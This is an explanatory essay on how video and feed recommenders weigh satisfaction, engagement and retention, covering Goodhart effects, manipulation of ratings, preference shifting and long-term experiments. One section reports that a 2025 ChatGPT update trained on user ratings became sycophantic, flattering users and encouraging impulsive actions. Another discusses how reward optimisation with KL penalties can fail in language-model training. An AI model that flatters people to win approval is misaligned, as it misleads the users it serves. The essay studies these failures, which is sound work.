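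A company can include satisfaction in the formula without having it as a goal. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms often want the weights that maximise long-term retention, or how many people keep using the service. If so, satisfaction is weighted only as far as it helps bring people back. Those weights are also hard to find, because experiments have to be so large and long that a company can try only a few combinations. Past data are misleading because the people and sessions that produce more likes also differ in other ways.

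YouTube says its system has two goals: helping viewers find videos they want to watch and maximising their long-term satisfaction. We can't tell from these goals how it chooses between A and B. There may not be one answer, because the weights differ between viewers. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* reports that they can also change for the same viewer from one moment to the next. Watch time may count for more on a television, and a like may count for more on a phone, where it is easier to give.

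The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) calls on platforms to publish the data and weights they use, along with their measures of long-term value to users. The measures would probably be more informative than the weights. A weight of 10 means little without knowing the scale of the prediction it multiplies, and a system like YouTube's, with roughly 10,000 parameters, has no short list of weights to publish. Outsiders could learn more from how many minutes of viewing a company has been willing to lose for each additional satisfied viewer.

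### When satisfaction costs watch time

Sometimes the loss is temporary. In Goodrow's account, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, watch time was down by 0.5% three weeks after YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. An experiment of one or two weeks would probably have shown only the loss.

Facebook saw the same pattern in reverse. It removed some of the quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users, with the largest effect on clickbait and on pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. If Facebook had judged the change by the first month alone, it would have removed a protection that was good for its business.

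Both examples concern general scores for the quality of a post or video, and a prediction of one viewer's satisfaction might behave differently. Engagement also turned out well in both, so neither company had to decide how to respond to a permanent loss of engagement. Such losses are possible in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, because a viewer may be better off with a less moreish feed but never return often enough to make up the missing views.

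Published results contain little evidence of how companies handle that choice. They mostly describe systems that a company has launched, and a change that raises satisfaction but permanently lowers watch time is less likely to be launched. YouTube is a partial exception. It accepted a 20% fall in views in 2012, but it gave up clicks in favour of watch time, which was also a measure of engagement.

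The way a company combines its signals affects how easily it can avoid giving up watch time for satisfaction. If a team lowers the weight on satisfaction whenever an experiment loses watch time, the weight will drift towards a level where satisfaction decides only between videos that people would watch for about equally long. A minimum level of satisfaction, set before the experiment by people whose targets don't depend on watch time, would make it harder to sacrifice satisfaction for watch time, though someone would still have to keep the minimum in place after seeing how much watch time was lost.

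## What goes wrong when the estimate becomes the target

Even if a platform gives predicted satisfaction a large weight and accepts the loss of watch time, it is still ranking videos by an estimate. The top-ranked videos are partly those that are good and partly those that the estimate rates too highly. This is a form of Goodhart's law, best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975.

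### Why a high score overstates value

Let *V* be a video's value to a viewer, *E* the error in the estimate and *M* the score that the platform uses for ranking, so that

M = V + E.

We can measure *V* and *E* relative to their averages, so that both have a mean of zero. Suppose they are independent, follow normal distributions and have the same variance. Then nothing mathematically distinguishes one from the other, and for any given score the expected value must equal the expected error. The two add up to *m*, so each is half of it:

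E[V | M = m] = m/2.

If a video scores 4, the platform should expect its value to be 2, half the score, and attribute the rest to luck. When the variances of V and E differ, the fraction is Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)) instead of ½.

Ranking by such a score is still worthwhile. If both variances are 1 and the platform shows the best-scoring of 100 candidates, that video will have an average score of about 3.5 and an average value of about 1.8. The average value would be 0 if the platform chose at random and 2.5 if it could measure *V* directly.

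Ranking videos by their raw scores goes wrong when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose, for illustration, that the videos' true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the error in a score has a standard deviation of 1 for videos with many survey answers and 3 for videos with few. A video's expected value is then half its score in the first group but only a tenth in the second. A video with few answers that scores 6 has an expected value of 0.6, while one with many answers that scores 2 has an expected value of 1. Ranking by raw scores would fill the top places with the videos that the platform knows least about.

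Multiplying each score by its own fraction fixes this. A model trained to predict survey answers does something similar without a separate step, because extreme predictions about unfamiliar videos tend to increase its errors. But this corrects only for chance variation in the answers, not for the difference between a satisfied answer and a real benefit, which the training data doesn't record.

Normal errors are also a fairly kind assumption, because very large ones almost never occur. In the table below, value is still normal with a variance of 1. One column uses a normal error, and the other uses an error with the same variance but a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are much more common. (Its density is 2 / (π(1 + e²)²), which falls with roughly the fourth power of the error.)

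| Score | Expected value with normal error | Expected value with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

At a score of 2, the score with heavy-tailed errors is the better guide to a video's value, because most of its errors are small. At 10, it gives almost no information about value. Value is normally distributed, and 5 or more is so rare that a very large error is a much more likely explanation. As the score rises further, the expected value falls towards zero, the average for all videos. Scores above 6 would occur about once in 90,000 videos with normal errors but roughly once in 1,000 with heavy-tailed errors, so a large platform would see them constantly.

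A platform can check for this by surveying randomly chosen viewers of the videos it ranks first. If its predictions are right on average but too high for those videos, the ranker is selecting for prediction errors. The survey answers need to be new, because the model may have fitted the chance variation in the old ones.

### When harder optimisation does harm

In the table, a platform that shows only videos scoring 10 does worse than one that accepts a score of 3. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses when this happens. It represents optimisation as keeping only the top share α of options by score, and examines how true value changes as α shrinks. Apart from one worst case, its theorems assume that error is independent of value. "Bounded" below means spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a power law is a heavy-tailed distribution.

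| Value | Error | As the platform becomes more selective |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Exponential | Expected value levels off |
| Normal | Normal | Expected value keeps rising, but the link between score and value slowly weakens among the survivors |
| Bounded | Power law | Expected value rises, then falls back towards the ordinary average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The score becomes an excellent guide |

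El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect "weak" if further optimisation is merely useless and "strong" if it is harmful. In the third case, better videos end up with lower scores than worse ones among those that survive. To pass a high threshold *m*, a video of value *g* needs an error of at least *m* − *g*, and under a power law the errors that pass a higher bar also exceed it by more on average. The average score of the survivors with value *g* is

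m + (m − g)/(β − 2),

where β is the power with which the error's density falls. With β = 3.5 and a threshold of 2, worthless videos that pass average 3.3, while perfect ones average 2.7. Sorting the survivors by score would therefore put the worthless ones first.

If value is bounded and the error follows a power law, harm can begin when the selected fraction α is close to √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and value over all options. By this rule, a platform with a correlation of 0.9 shouldn't be more selective than the top 49%. To select the top 1% safely, it would need a correlation of 0.99995. These limits depend heavily on the assumptions. In one example where value also follows a power law, but with a thinner tail than the error, harm begins only at about the top one in four million.

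Harm here means doing worse than with less optimisation. As long as error is independent of value, a video with a high score can't be worse than average in expectation. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (2023), an essay with a similar model, uses "catastrophic" for cases where extreme selection does no better than choosing at random. One reader objected that the word is too strong for a return to the starting point.

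Outcomes can be much worse when the error is not independent of the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of value, but has a thicker tail for worse options. Selecting harder on the estimate then drives the expected value down without limit. Thin tails don't guarantee safety either. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives a case in which value falls to its minimum, and falls faster when the error has a thinner tail.

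For normal distributions, Majka and El-Mhamdi's analysis implies that each extra point of score changes expected value by

(Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(E) + 2c),

where *c* is the covariance of value and error. They consider only cases where value varies more than error, which keeps the fraction positive. If Var(V) is 1, Var(E) is 4 and *c* is −1.5, it is −0.25, so a score of 4 implies an expected value of −1. (These figures are illustrative.) The score would be this perverse if bad videos attracted by far the most inflated ratings, as confident promises of a cure might.

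Measurement errors can distort a ranking even when they don't favour bad videos. In an example from the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, normally distributed errors affect only videos whose value lies between −1 and 1. The very highest scores then all go to these middling videos, because excellent videos have no error that could raise their scores above their true value. If every video had errors of that size, higher scores would again go with higher value. A platform that improves its measurements only for its best videos could therefore make its ranking worse.

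### Weaker optimisation and several proxies

If expected value peaks at a score of 3, the platform can treat every higher score as 3 and choose at random among videos scoring 3 or more. It can also stop adjusting its model once fresh survey answers stop improving, even if the predicted score is still rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest this kind of early stopping, but note that nobody can calculate exactly when to stop without knowing the true values.

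Developers of language models often limit how far a new system departs from the old one by adding a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of a system's outputs have changed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this safeguard can fail. If the error in the score has a heavy tail, some systems can still reach an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than the original.

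This happens because KL divergence rises only slightly when a rare output becomes common. Suppose a recommender raises the chance of showing one unusual video from one in a million to one in a hundred. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, but the score may rise enormously. Chi-squared divergence, a stricter measure, is about 100 for the same change. The discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* cites a later proof that limiting chi-squared divergence bounds the gap between score and value. But under that limit, the new system can't recommend any video far more often than the old one did, even a rare video that deserves it.

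Combining several proxies helps if their errors are independent. Averaging reduces ordinary errors, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that the average still has as heavy a tail as the worst proxy. The median resists an extreme estimate, just as it resists a false rating, provided most of the proxies are sound.

The proxies should be as unlike each other as possible. Watch time, likes and star ratings can all reflect the same first impression, so together they may be little better than one measure. A survey a month later, a quiz or an expert's judgement would be more likely to differ from them, and a widening gap is a warning. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest choosing at random which measure will count. A creator who doesn't know whether next month's ranking will depend on ratings or quiz results would have to do well on both.

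### Creators and coordinated accounts

The errors described so far are unintentional, but creators and others also have reasons to cause them on purpose. A creator can ask viewers for five stars before they have tried the advice in the video. If the platform rewards visits to reference sites, she can offer a prize to anyone who finds a word in an encyclopedia article. Because Facebook gave items points for comments, people posted single characters as comments to push items up the feed.

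Such requests usually raise one signal more than the others. For example, comments double but get shorter, or visits to an article rise but most visitors leave within seconds. The platform can give a signal less weight when its usual relation to the others changes. It can also rely more on surveys shown to viewers it selects, at times the creator can't predict.

Few viewers answer surveys, so a small number of false answers can change a result. If 2 of a video's 5 honest answers are favourable, adding 5 dishonest favourable ones raises the share from 40% to 70%. Correcting for response bias can make this worse, because it gives more weight to answers from people who rarely respond. Suppose someone controls 100 accounts that have ignored earlier surveys, and the platform estimates their chance of answering at 1%. If they all answer, each answer gets a weight of 100, so together they count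 as much as 10,000 viewers. Treating every response probability below 5% as 5% cuts that to 2,000. (These figures are illustrative.) Designers clip weights in this way to make their estimates more stable, and it also limits what an attacker can gain. They could also cap the combined influence of accounts that behave alike, as some robust voting systems do.

Hoang points out that a system that makes billions of decisions a day makes thousands of mistakes a day even if it is right 99.9999% of the time. An attacker who finds a mistake can submit only cases of that kind, so the average error rate is a poor guide to the damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise the possibility that attackers could deliberately thicken the tail of the error, which would make optimisation itself more harmful. When a mistake about a video could hurt someone, as with videos about cures, a sudden jump to a very high score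 is a good reason for a person to check the video before the platform promotes it.

### Viewers who steer their own feeds

Viewers also change their behaviour, often to improve their own recommendations. Someone may enjoy a cat video but skip it because she doesn't want many more like it. Suppose, for illustration, that watching it is worth 1 to her, but she expects that doing so would make three later recommendations worse by 0.5 each. She is better off skipping it, since the expected loss of 1.5 is larger than the gain. A system that treats her behaviour as a response to the video alone will wrongly infer that she dislikes cat videos.

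In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do this. They built a music player and recruited 750 participants for two listening sessions each. They told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and told the others only that the researchers wanted to learn about people's musical tastes. Before the second session, each person saw one of three descriptions of how the algorithm worked. The researchers controlled the songs, so the player's actual response to people's behaviour couldn't explain differences between the groups.

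People who read that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who read that it mainly used listening time. Some may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. But people who expected recommendations also behaved differently from those who didn't, which is hard to explain if people were just following the description. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapted their behaviour on real platforms. Some kept separate accounts for different moods or browsed in a private window to keep a session out of their history.

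The experiment used songs, and its instructions drew attention to the algorithm, so the effect may be smaller on a video site. Even so, what a like means evidently depends partly on what people believe it will do. If YouTube announced that it would give likes more weight, people might press the button more often and for different reasons, and a model trained on last year's likes would then give wrong estimates.

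A viewer who skips a video strategically may still be expressing what she wants her feed to become, which is closer to her volition than an impulsive click. But it is a mistake to treat the skip as a rating of the video. A platform can give people a separate way to say "I enjoyed this, but don't show me more", so that they have less reason to disguise their reactions. If reactions to the same videos change when the platform changes or explains its algorithm, the platform needs new survey answers before it relies on the old weights.

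### Changing what people want

A system can also raise its score by changing the viewer's tastes. If it can satisfy a taste for celebrity gossip more easily than a taste for Spanish cinema, its score will rise once she prefers gossip. Rewarding engagement over a long period and letting the system learn which sequences of videos produce it can lead to this, even if nobody programs it as a goal.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose checking how a recommender would change people's tastes before a company launches it. They train a model on past recommendations and choices to predict how people's tastes develop, then simulate how the same people's tastes would change under the new system.

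The next step is to decide which changes are suspicious. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define good changes. Instead they choose a set of "safe" ones as a reference, such as how tastes would develop under random recommendations, and measure how far the new system departs from them. If *x* describes the video that the viewer chooses, *u* describes the tastes she has developed and *s* the tastes she would have had in the safe case, the distance is the average of

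D = Σ (xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · sₜ)

over the possible courses her tastes could take. Each product is the value of the video according to one set of tastes. If tonight's video is worth 0.9 to her now but would have been worth 0.3 in the safe case, it adds 0.6 to the distance. (These values are illustrative.) The designers can then penalise the recommender for a large *D* during training.

In simulations, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove a varied group of users towards the same taste. One that optimised only for the next choice did the same, though less strongly. By Carroll and colleagues' measure, the long-term system was 35% worse than the next-choice system, which was 40% worse than the system with the penalty. The penalised system still produced engagement.

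These tests used only simulated people, and the method assumes that the designers know how tastes translate into choices. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet measured harmful influence of this kind on real platforms. Their list of safe changes is also bound to be incomplete, so the penalty will discourage some good ones. For example, it would penalise the Spanish learner's lessons for leading her to love Spanish cinema, because random videos would never have done so. The penalty is therefore better used as a warning than as a rule for choosing videos. When many users' tastes converge, or move far from what the simulation predicts without the recommender, the platform could ask some of them whether they welcome the change.

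A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows why tests on past data can miss this problem. They generated 100,000 simple recommenders for an artificial user whose stated preference drifts towards whatever she has already seen, then chose between them using a test that underestimated the drift. Test scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the recommender with the best test score had a true score of 986, while another had a true score of 56,539. One artificial user can't show how common such failures are, but any test on old logs has the same weakness, because the people in the logs never used the new recommender.

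### Sleep reminders that kept people awake

One of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, ran into a related problem when it tried to reduce late-night viewing. It asked 28 celebrities to record friendly videos, mostly under thirty seconds, telling viewers it was time to go to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analysed what happened between 29 April and 6 May 2022.

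The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. When these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a small bonus to the scores of the reminder videos, making them more likely to appear. The bonus stopped after a user's first reminder. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18.5% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the second.

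| | During the campaign | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | Still 3.6% to 6.9% higher through the eighth week |
| Total use of the app | +2.18% | About 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks, then no clear difference |
| Time watching live streams | No clear change | No clear change |

Luo and colleagues call their explanation "forced exploration". They think the recommender had underestimated some people's interest in celebrities and rarely showed them celebrity videos, so it had little chance to correct the estimate. When the campaign showed them one anyway, they responded, and the system learned from the response to offer more videos they wanted to watch, which kept them up later.

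The changes in people's feeds give this some support. Categories popular with fans of celebrity content tended to gain a larger share of recommendations, and the changes outlasted the campaign. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, was unaffected. If the reminders had only made people fonder of the app, live viewing would probably have risen too.

Other findings fit less well. Games gained about 3.9% in share during the campaign, while celebrity entertainment gained only 1.5%. If people who stay up late watch more videos about games, later viewing could have partly caused the change in the feed, rather than the reverse. The theory also predicts the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups aren't statistically significant. Luo and colleagues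 also can't rule out that the videos worked as advertising for the platform.

The rise in use is hard to dismiss. The analysis counts each person's eight days as separate observations, which overstates its precision, but even with the most pessimistic correction, the rise in total use is more than four standard errors from zero. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among those who saw a reminder because of the bonus, which is a surprisingly large response to one short video.

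The study describes the new recommendations as better matched to users, but it measured only behaviour and leaves open the effect on people's welfare. Someone who watched more after 1 a.m. presumably slept less. The recommender had no data on sleep, so it could use a viewer's response to a health message only to predict what would hold their attention. A platform that runs a health campaign could exclude responses to it from the training data. It should also monitor how the feed changes after the campaign ends, because this campaign would have looked like a success if judged by how many people saw the reminders.

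### Ratings that rewarded flattery

Explicit approval can also be a misleading signal, as OpenAI found with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update that made the chatbot noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

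Optimising for ratings may lead a video recommender to pick videos that flatter the viewer, much as it may lead a chatbot to flatter the user directly. The man with the sore back may give a better rating to a video that says he was right to distrust his doctor than to one that says he should make an appointment.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and users in small A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. The A/B tests couldn't have established whether the update was sycophantic, because they relied on much the same user approval that it had learned to win. A video platform that trains its ranker on satisfaction surveys needs at least one measure of success that those surveys don't influence, and someone with the authority to stop a launch when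 that measure gets worse.

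## Testing whether viewers are better off

To test whether a ranking leaves viewers better off, a platform needs a measure of success that the ranking hasn't learned to raise, and an experiment long enough for that measure to change.

### Designing the test

To find out whether giving predicted satisfaction more weight helps viewers, a platform should randomly assign them to the old or new ranking and keep them there for about six months. The assignment should be random because people who choose a new feed differ from those who don't.

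After one, three and six months, the platform could ask a random sample of each group whether they are glad of the time they spent on the site in the past month. It could also give both groups a short quiz on common health claims. It should not use the answers to train either ranking. Delaying the question gives the man with the sore back time to find out whether the stretches worked, and the quiz can reveal a false belief that he would never report.

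The samples have to include people who have stopped visiting. Suppose each ranking goes to 1,000 people and satisfies 600 of them, but the new one drives away 200 of the 400 who are dissatisfied. A survey of the people who still visit would find 75% satisfied with the new ranking and 60% with the old, although the new ranking satisfied nobody extra. (The figures in this example and the next are illustrative.)

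An average can also hide harm to the people who use the site most. If nine viewers in ten are light users who gain 0.05 points on a survey scale, and the tenth is a heavy user who loses 0.3, the average change is a gain of 0.015 points. The platform should report results for heavy users separately, and should define them by how much they watched before the test, because the new ranking may turn light users into heavy ones.

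Effects on people's overall attitudes are usually small, so the test needs many answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

16 / d²

answers from each group. That is 1,600 for a difference of 0.1 but 40,000 for a difference of 0.02. If only 2% of people respond, the platform would have to survey two million in each group. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes can affect how many people report particular experiences, such as harassment, but seldom change satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. A survey that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that the ranking made none. Asking the same people before the test begins makes the comparison more precise. If their earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, the test needs only about half as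 many people.

*What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* found little or no published work on how people's experience of a recommender develops over time, or on how long changes take to have an effect. Its news recommender, POPROX, rotates the questions in its weekly survey over five weeks, so the researchers can ask about several aspects of people's experience without a long questionnaire. Some questions cover all of the past week's newsletters and others cover a single one.

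### What one or two weeks can miss

Companies usually test for much less than six months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, and that a typical one lasts three days to three months. Kuaishou tested EASQ for seven days, and Google tested its YouTube Shorts model for 14.

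Some effects are largest at the beginning. When Pinterest added badges to its app, the number of people using it each day rose by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Other effects grow. Participants in the workshop said that on social media, a ranking change's effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If it approaches that size along a simple exponential curve, the effect after *t* days is a fraction

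1 − 2^(−t/30)

of the final one. That comes to 15% after a week, 28% after two weeks and 88% after three months. A two-week test could then miss a real effect altogether, because a company has much less chance of detecting a change that is only a quarter of its eventual size.

A short test is also more likely to include frequent visitors than occasional ones. A daily visitor is certain to appear in a one-week experiment, but someone who visits once a month, on a random day, has only about a 23% chance. The platform could therefore learn least about people its recommendations have failed to attract, and might never observe those who have already left.

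Short tests still tend to get the direction of an effect right. According to Sigerson and colleagues, Netflix would have made the same launch decision after two weeks as after two months in 95% of 200 tests. Microsoft said it couldn't find an experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. This is good evidence that the effects of most changes don't reverse, although the workshop's participants note that systematic public evidence on how effects develop is scarce. Two months is also a short time for slow effects to appear, such as a viewer learning a language or forming a habit of watching until 2 a.m.

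The exceptions matter more here, because the effects of changing content quality are among the most likely to reverse. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, once made its results deliberately less relevant for some users. At first, those users reworded their searches to complete the same tasks, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A company that counted searches in the first week might have concluded that worse results made people more interested in searching. The early change in use was also the opposite of the later one when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos and when Facebook removed quality scores.

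Running the test for longer creates other difficulties. Engineers may keep improving the new ranking, so that after six months they are measuring a series of changes instead of the original one. The ranking may also keep learning from viewers' behaviour, including that of viewers in the other group. And if the new version is better, half the participants go without it for six months.

### Return visits

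Many platforms measure long-term success by retention, meaning whether people keep coming back. Retention has some advantages over watch time. A video can play to the end on an unattended phone, but someone usually has to decide to open the app. A misleading thumbnail may get a click today but make the viewer less likely to return next week.

It is difficult to work out which video brought her back, though. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, 2023) describes a program at Kuaishou that learns from whole sequences of recommendations and tries to minimise the total time between sessions. Kuaishou reports that the system improved retention and increased the number of daily users. But this measure favours a viewer who reopens the app a minute after closing it over one who returns hours later, even though the first viewer may be returning because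 she can't leave the app alone.

*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) interprets returns to Pinterest more specifically, by looking at whether people go back to the pictures and links, called Pins, that they saved. Of the users who saved a Pin, 14.6% saw it again the same day and 19.5% saw it the next day, but the share fell to 8.7% on the ninth day. People who opened a saved Pin were more likely to keep using Pinterest than people who only saw it again.

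Going back to a saved recipe is better evidence of usefulness than reopening the app, because the person is returning to something they meant to keep. But, as *Save, Revisit, Retain* acknowledges, active users may come back sooner whether or not they save anything. To find out whether saving causes people to return, Pinterest could make the save button more prominent for a randomly chosen group of users and compare their later visits with everyone else's.

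Meta links individual videos to retention by asking viewers in a survey whether they expect to return. The answers helped Bakhshi and colleagues' model predict next-day visits, especially for people with little recorded activity. When one person who returned was randomly paired with one who didn't, the model gave the returner the higher score 70% of the time with the survey answer and 63% without it.

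Bakhshi and colleagues then trained a model to predict a favourable answer for every recommendation. If *p* is the predicted probability, the ranking system

- adds a fixed bonus α to the video's score if *p* is above 0.76;
- subtracts β(0.38 − p) if *p* is below 0.38;
- leaves the score alone otherwise.

A video with a *p* of 0.5 therefore keeps its old score, which limits the damage from uncertain predictions. A 14-day A/B test produced these changes:

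| Measure | Change | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.03% | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.17% | ±0.10 |
| Skip rate | −0.19% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

The gain in sessions is three extra visits in 10,000, and its margin of error only just excludes zero. The fall in complaints is larger and is better evidence that people disliked fewer of the videos they saw. While developing the survey, Meta had also asked people whether a video was worth their time. Answers to that question would have been a useful outcome for the test because the ranking hadn't learned from them, but the published results cover only behaviour and content quality.

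### Predicting the long run from the short run

A company that can't wait six months for a result can try to predict it using a surrogate outcome, a short-term measure that stands in for the long-term effect. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed a way to combine several such measures into one prediction, which they call a surrogate index.

The company begins with past viewers whose long-term outcome *Y* it already knows, for instance the number of days they visited over six months. It trains a model to predict *Y* from their short-term behaviour *S* and background *X*:

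h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

Next it runs a short experiment, uses the model to predict each participant's long-term outcome, and compares the averages:

estimated long-term effect = average h with the new ranking − average h with the old ranking.

Suppose the model predicts 5 + 18·*v* + 2·*k* days of use over six months, where *v* is the number of days a viewer visited in the first week and *k* is the number of videos she saved. If the new ranking raises the average *v* by 0.02 and the average *k* by 0.1, the predicted gain is 18 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.56 days.

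The main assumption is that the new ranking affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures. *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2024) writes this as

q(x, a, s) = q(x, s),

where *q* is the expected long-term outcome and *a* is what the system recommended. Once we know a viewer's background and her first week of behaviour, knowing which videos she saw must tell us nothing more about her future.

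This assumption can easily fail. Suppose two viewers each visit on five days, one because she is learning Spanish and the other because she keeps clicking misleading thumbnails and never finds what they show. If they have the same background and save the same number of videos, the index predicts the same future for both, but by the third month the second viewer may have lost patience and left. The company could add more measures, such as survey answers or how often people close a video at once, but it can never be sure that it has included everything that matters. A permanent change to the ranking makes the problem worse because it keeps affecting viewers after the first week.

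The model also has to separate the effects of behaviour from its causes. People with a lot of free time visit more in the first week and in every later month. In the example, one extra day in the first week went with 18 extra days over six months, but perhaps only 6 of those were caused by it. An experiment that raises visits doesn't give anyone more free time, so in that case 0.02 extra visits in the first week would add 0.12 days over six months, rather than the 0.36 the index predicts. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, that compared several such methods with the true long-term effects. The methods often gave biased answers, and some got the direction of the effect wrong.

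A biased index can still lead to good decisions if it mostly gets the direction of an effect right. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), the analysis of Netflix's 200 tests, examined models that predict an outcome from its own earlier values, such as later viewing from early viewing. It concluded that they were reliable enough that running more short tests would benefit the company more than waiting for surer results. Participants in the 2026 workshop likewise found that elaborate indices seldom did much better than early measurements of the outcome itself, and that managers distrusted an index when nobody could explain why it had changed.

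Companies can avoid the problem of free time by comparing the short-term and long-term effects of past experiments, and looking for short-term measures that go with lasting gains. But one group in an experiment may happen to contain slightly keener viewers, who will visit more in both the first week and the sixth month even if both groups have the same ranking. Across hundreds of experiments, these chance differences will make the two measures seem closely linked.

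One remedy is to split each experiment's participants randomly into two halves and measure the short-term effect in one half and the long-term effect in the other. A real effect appears in both halves, while chance variation in one is unrelated to chance variation in the other. This still requires many long experiments, at least one for every measure in the index, and few platforms have enough. The long experiments they do have aren't typical either, because companies usually stop a test early when the result is clearly bad.

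An index can also stop working once people use it as a target. A workshop participant described a company that finds that engagement on day 7 correlates with engagement on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. The notifications would raise day-7 engagement, but that increase wouldn't help the company predict engagement on day 60.

Mathematically, *Y* can be any long-term outcome, such as a quiz score after six months or whether viewers then say they are glad they used the site. But the company would have to collect those answers from thousands of people before it could train the model. An index trained on return visits can only predict return visits, so better short-term signals won't make it an estimate of benefit.

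### When returning does people no good

A viewer who returns to a video site has chosen it over other things she could have done. That choice is evidence that the site is worth her time if she can foresee how the visit will go and acts on what she foresees. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a viewer who misjudges how long she will stay can keep returning to a feed that leaves her worse off. Helping a viewer can also reduce his visits. If the physiotherapist's video leads to treatment that cures the man's back pain, he has no reason to watch another.

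The same difficulty applies to the extra viewing that a recommender produces. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimated this extra viewing for Netflix in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*. Using data on two million US users and about 7,000 titles, they built a model in which each person chooses one title a day, or none. The value of a title depends on the person's tastes, with a bonus if Netflix recommends it. To separate the bonus from the tastes, they compared cases where the system made different recommendations even though all its data on the viewer and the titles were similar. They then simulated what people would have watched under simpler systems.

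| Replacement for the current system | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| An older personalised method called matrix factorisation | −4% |
| Recommending the most popular titles to everyone | −12% |
| Recommending titles at random | −16% |

These figures come from a model, but Zielnicki and colleagues also ran an experiment that randomly changed how often people saw different categories of title. The model predicted fairly well which titles people would switch between, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the results.

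Zielnicki and colleagues also asked why people who receive a recommendation for a title are more likely to watch it than the average person who doesn't receive one. About 51% of the difference arises because they were more likely to watch it anyway. Another 42% arises because the system finds people on whom a recommendation has an unusually large effect, and only 7% is the effect that recommending the title would have on anyone. Netflix's system is good at finding people it can persuade to watch. Some of them may enjoy a film they would have missed, while others may have preferred to sleep. The researchers decline to make precise claims about the value to users because different explanations for the extra viewing would have different implications for welfare.

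Economists look for problems of self-control by offering people a way to restrict their own future behaviour. A platform could let a random group of viewers set a daily limit that takes effect the next day and can't be removed until the day after. Suppose average viewing falls from 60 minutes a day to 50 in this group and stays at 60 in a comparison group. People who expected to watch the right amount had no reason to set a limit that would stop them. Most of the ten-minute drop is therefore viewing that people didn't want when they set their limits but would otherwise have done.

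The test would probably miss people who don't realise how long they will stay, because they won't set a limit. The platform could find some of them by asking people to predict how much they will watch in the coming week and comparing that with how much they do watch. It could also pay people to watch less for a month and see whether they keep watching less after the payments stop. If they do, their earlier viewing was partly habit, and their regular visits were weaker evidence of what they wanted than they seemed. None of this proves that viewers' plans were wiser than their later choices, since someone may be right to abandon a plan.

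A person can also choose to use a platform with full self-control and still wish it didn't exist. Suppose all of a student's friends watch the same short videos and talk about them the next day. The illustrative values below measure how well off she is, in dollars a month, compared with a world in which nobody has the app.

| Her situation | Value to her |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses the app, including her | −20 |
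| Everyone except her uses it | −70 |
| Nobody uses it | 0 |

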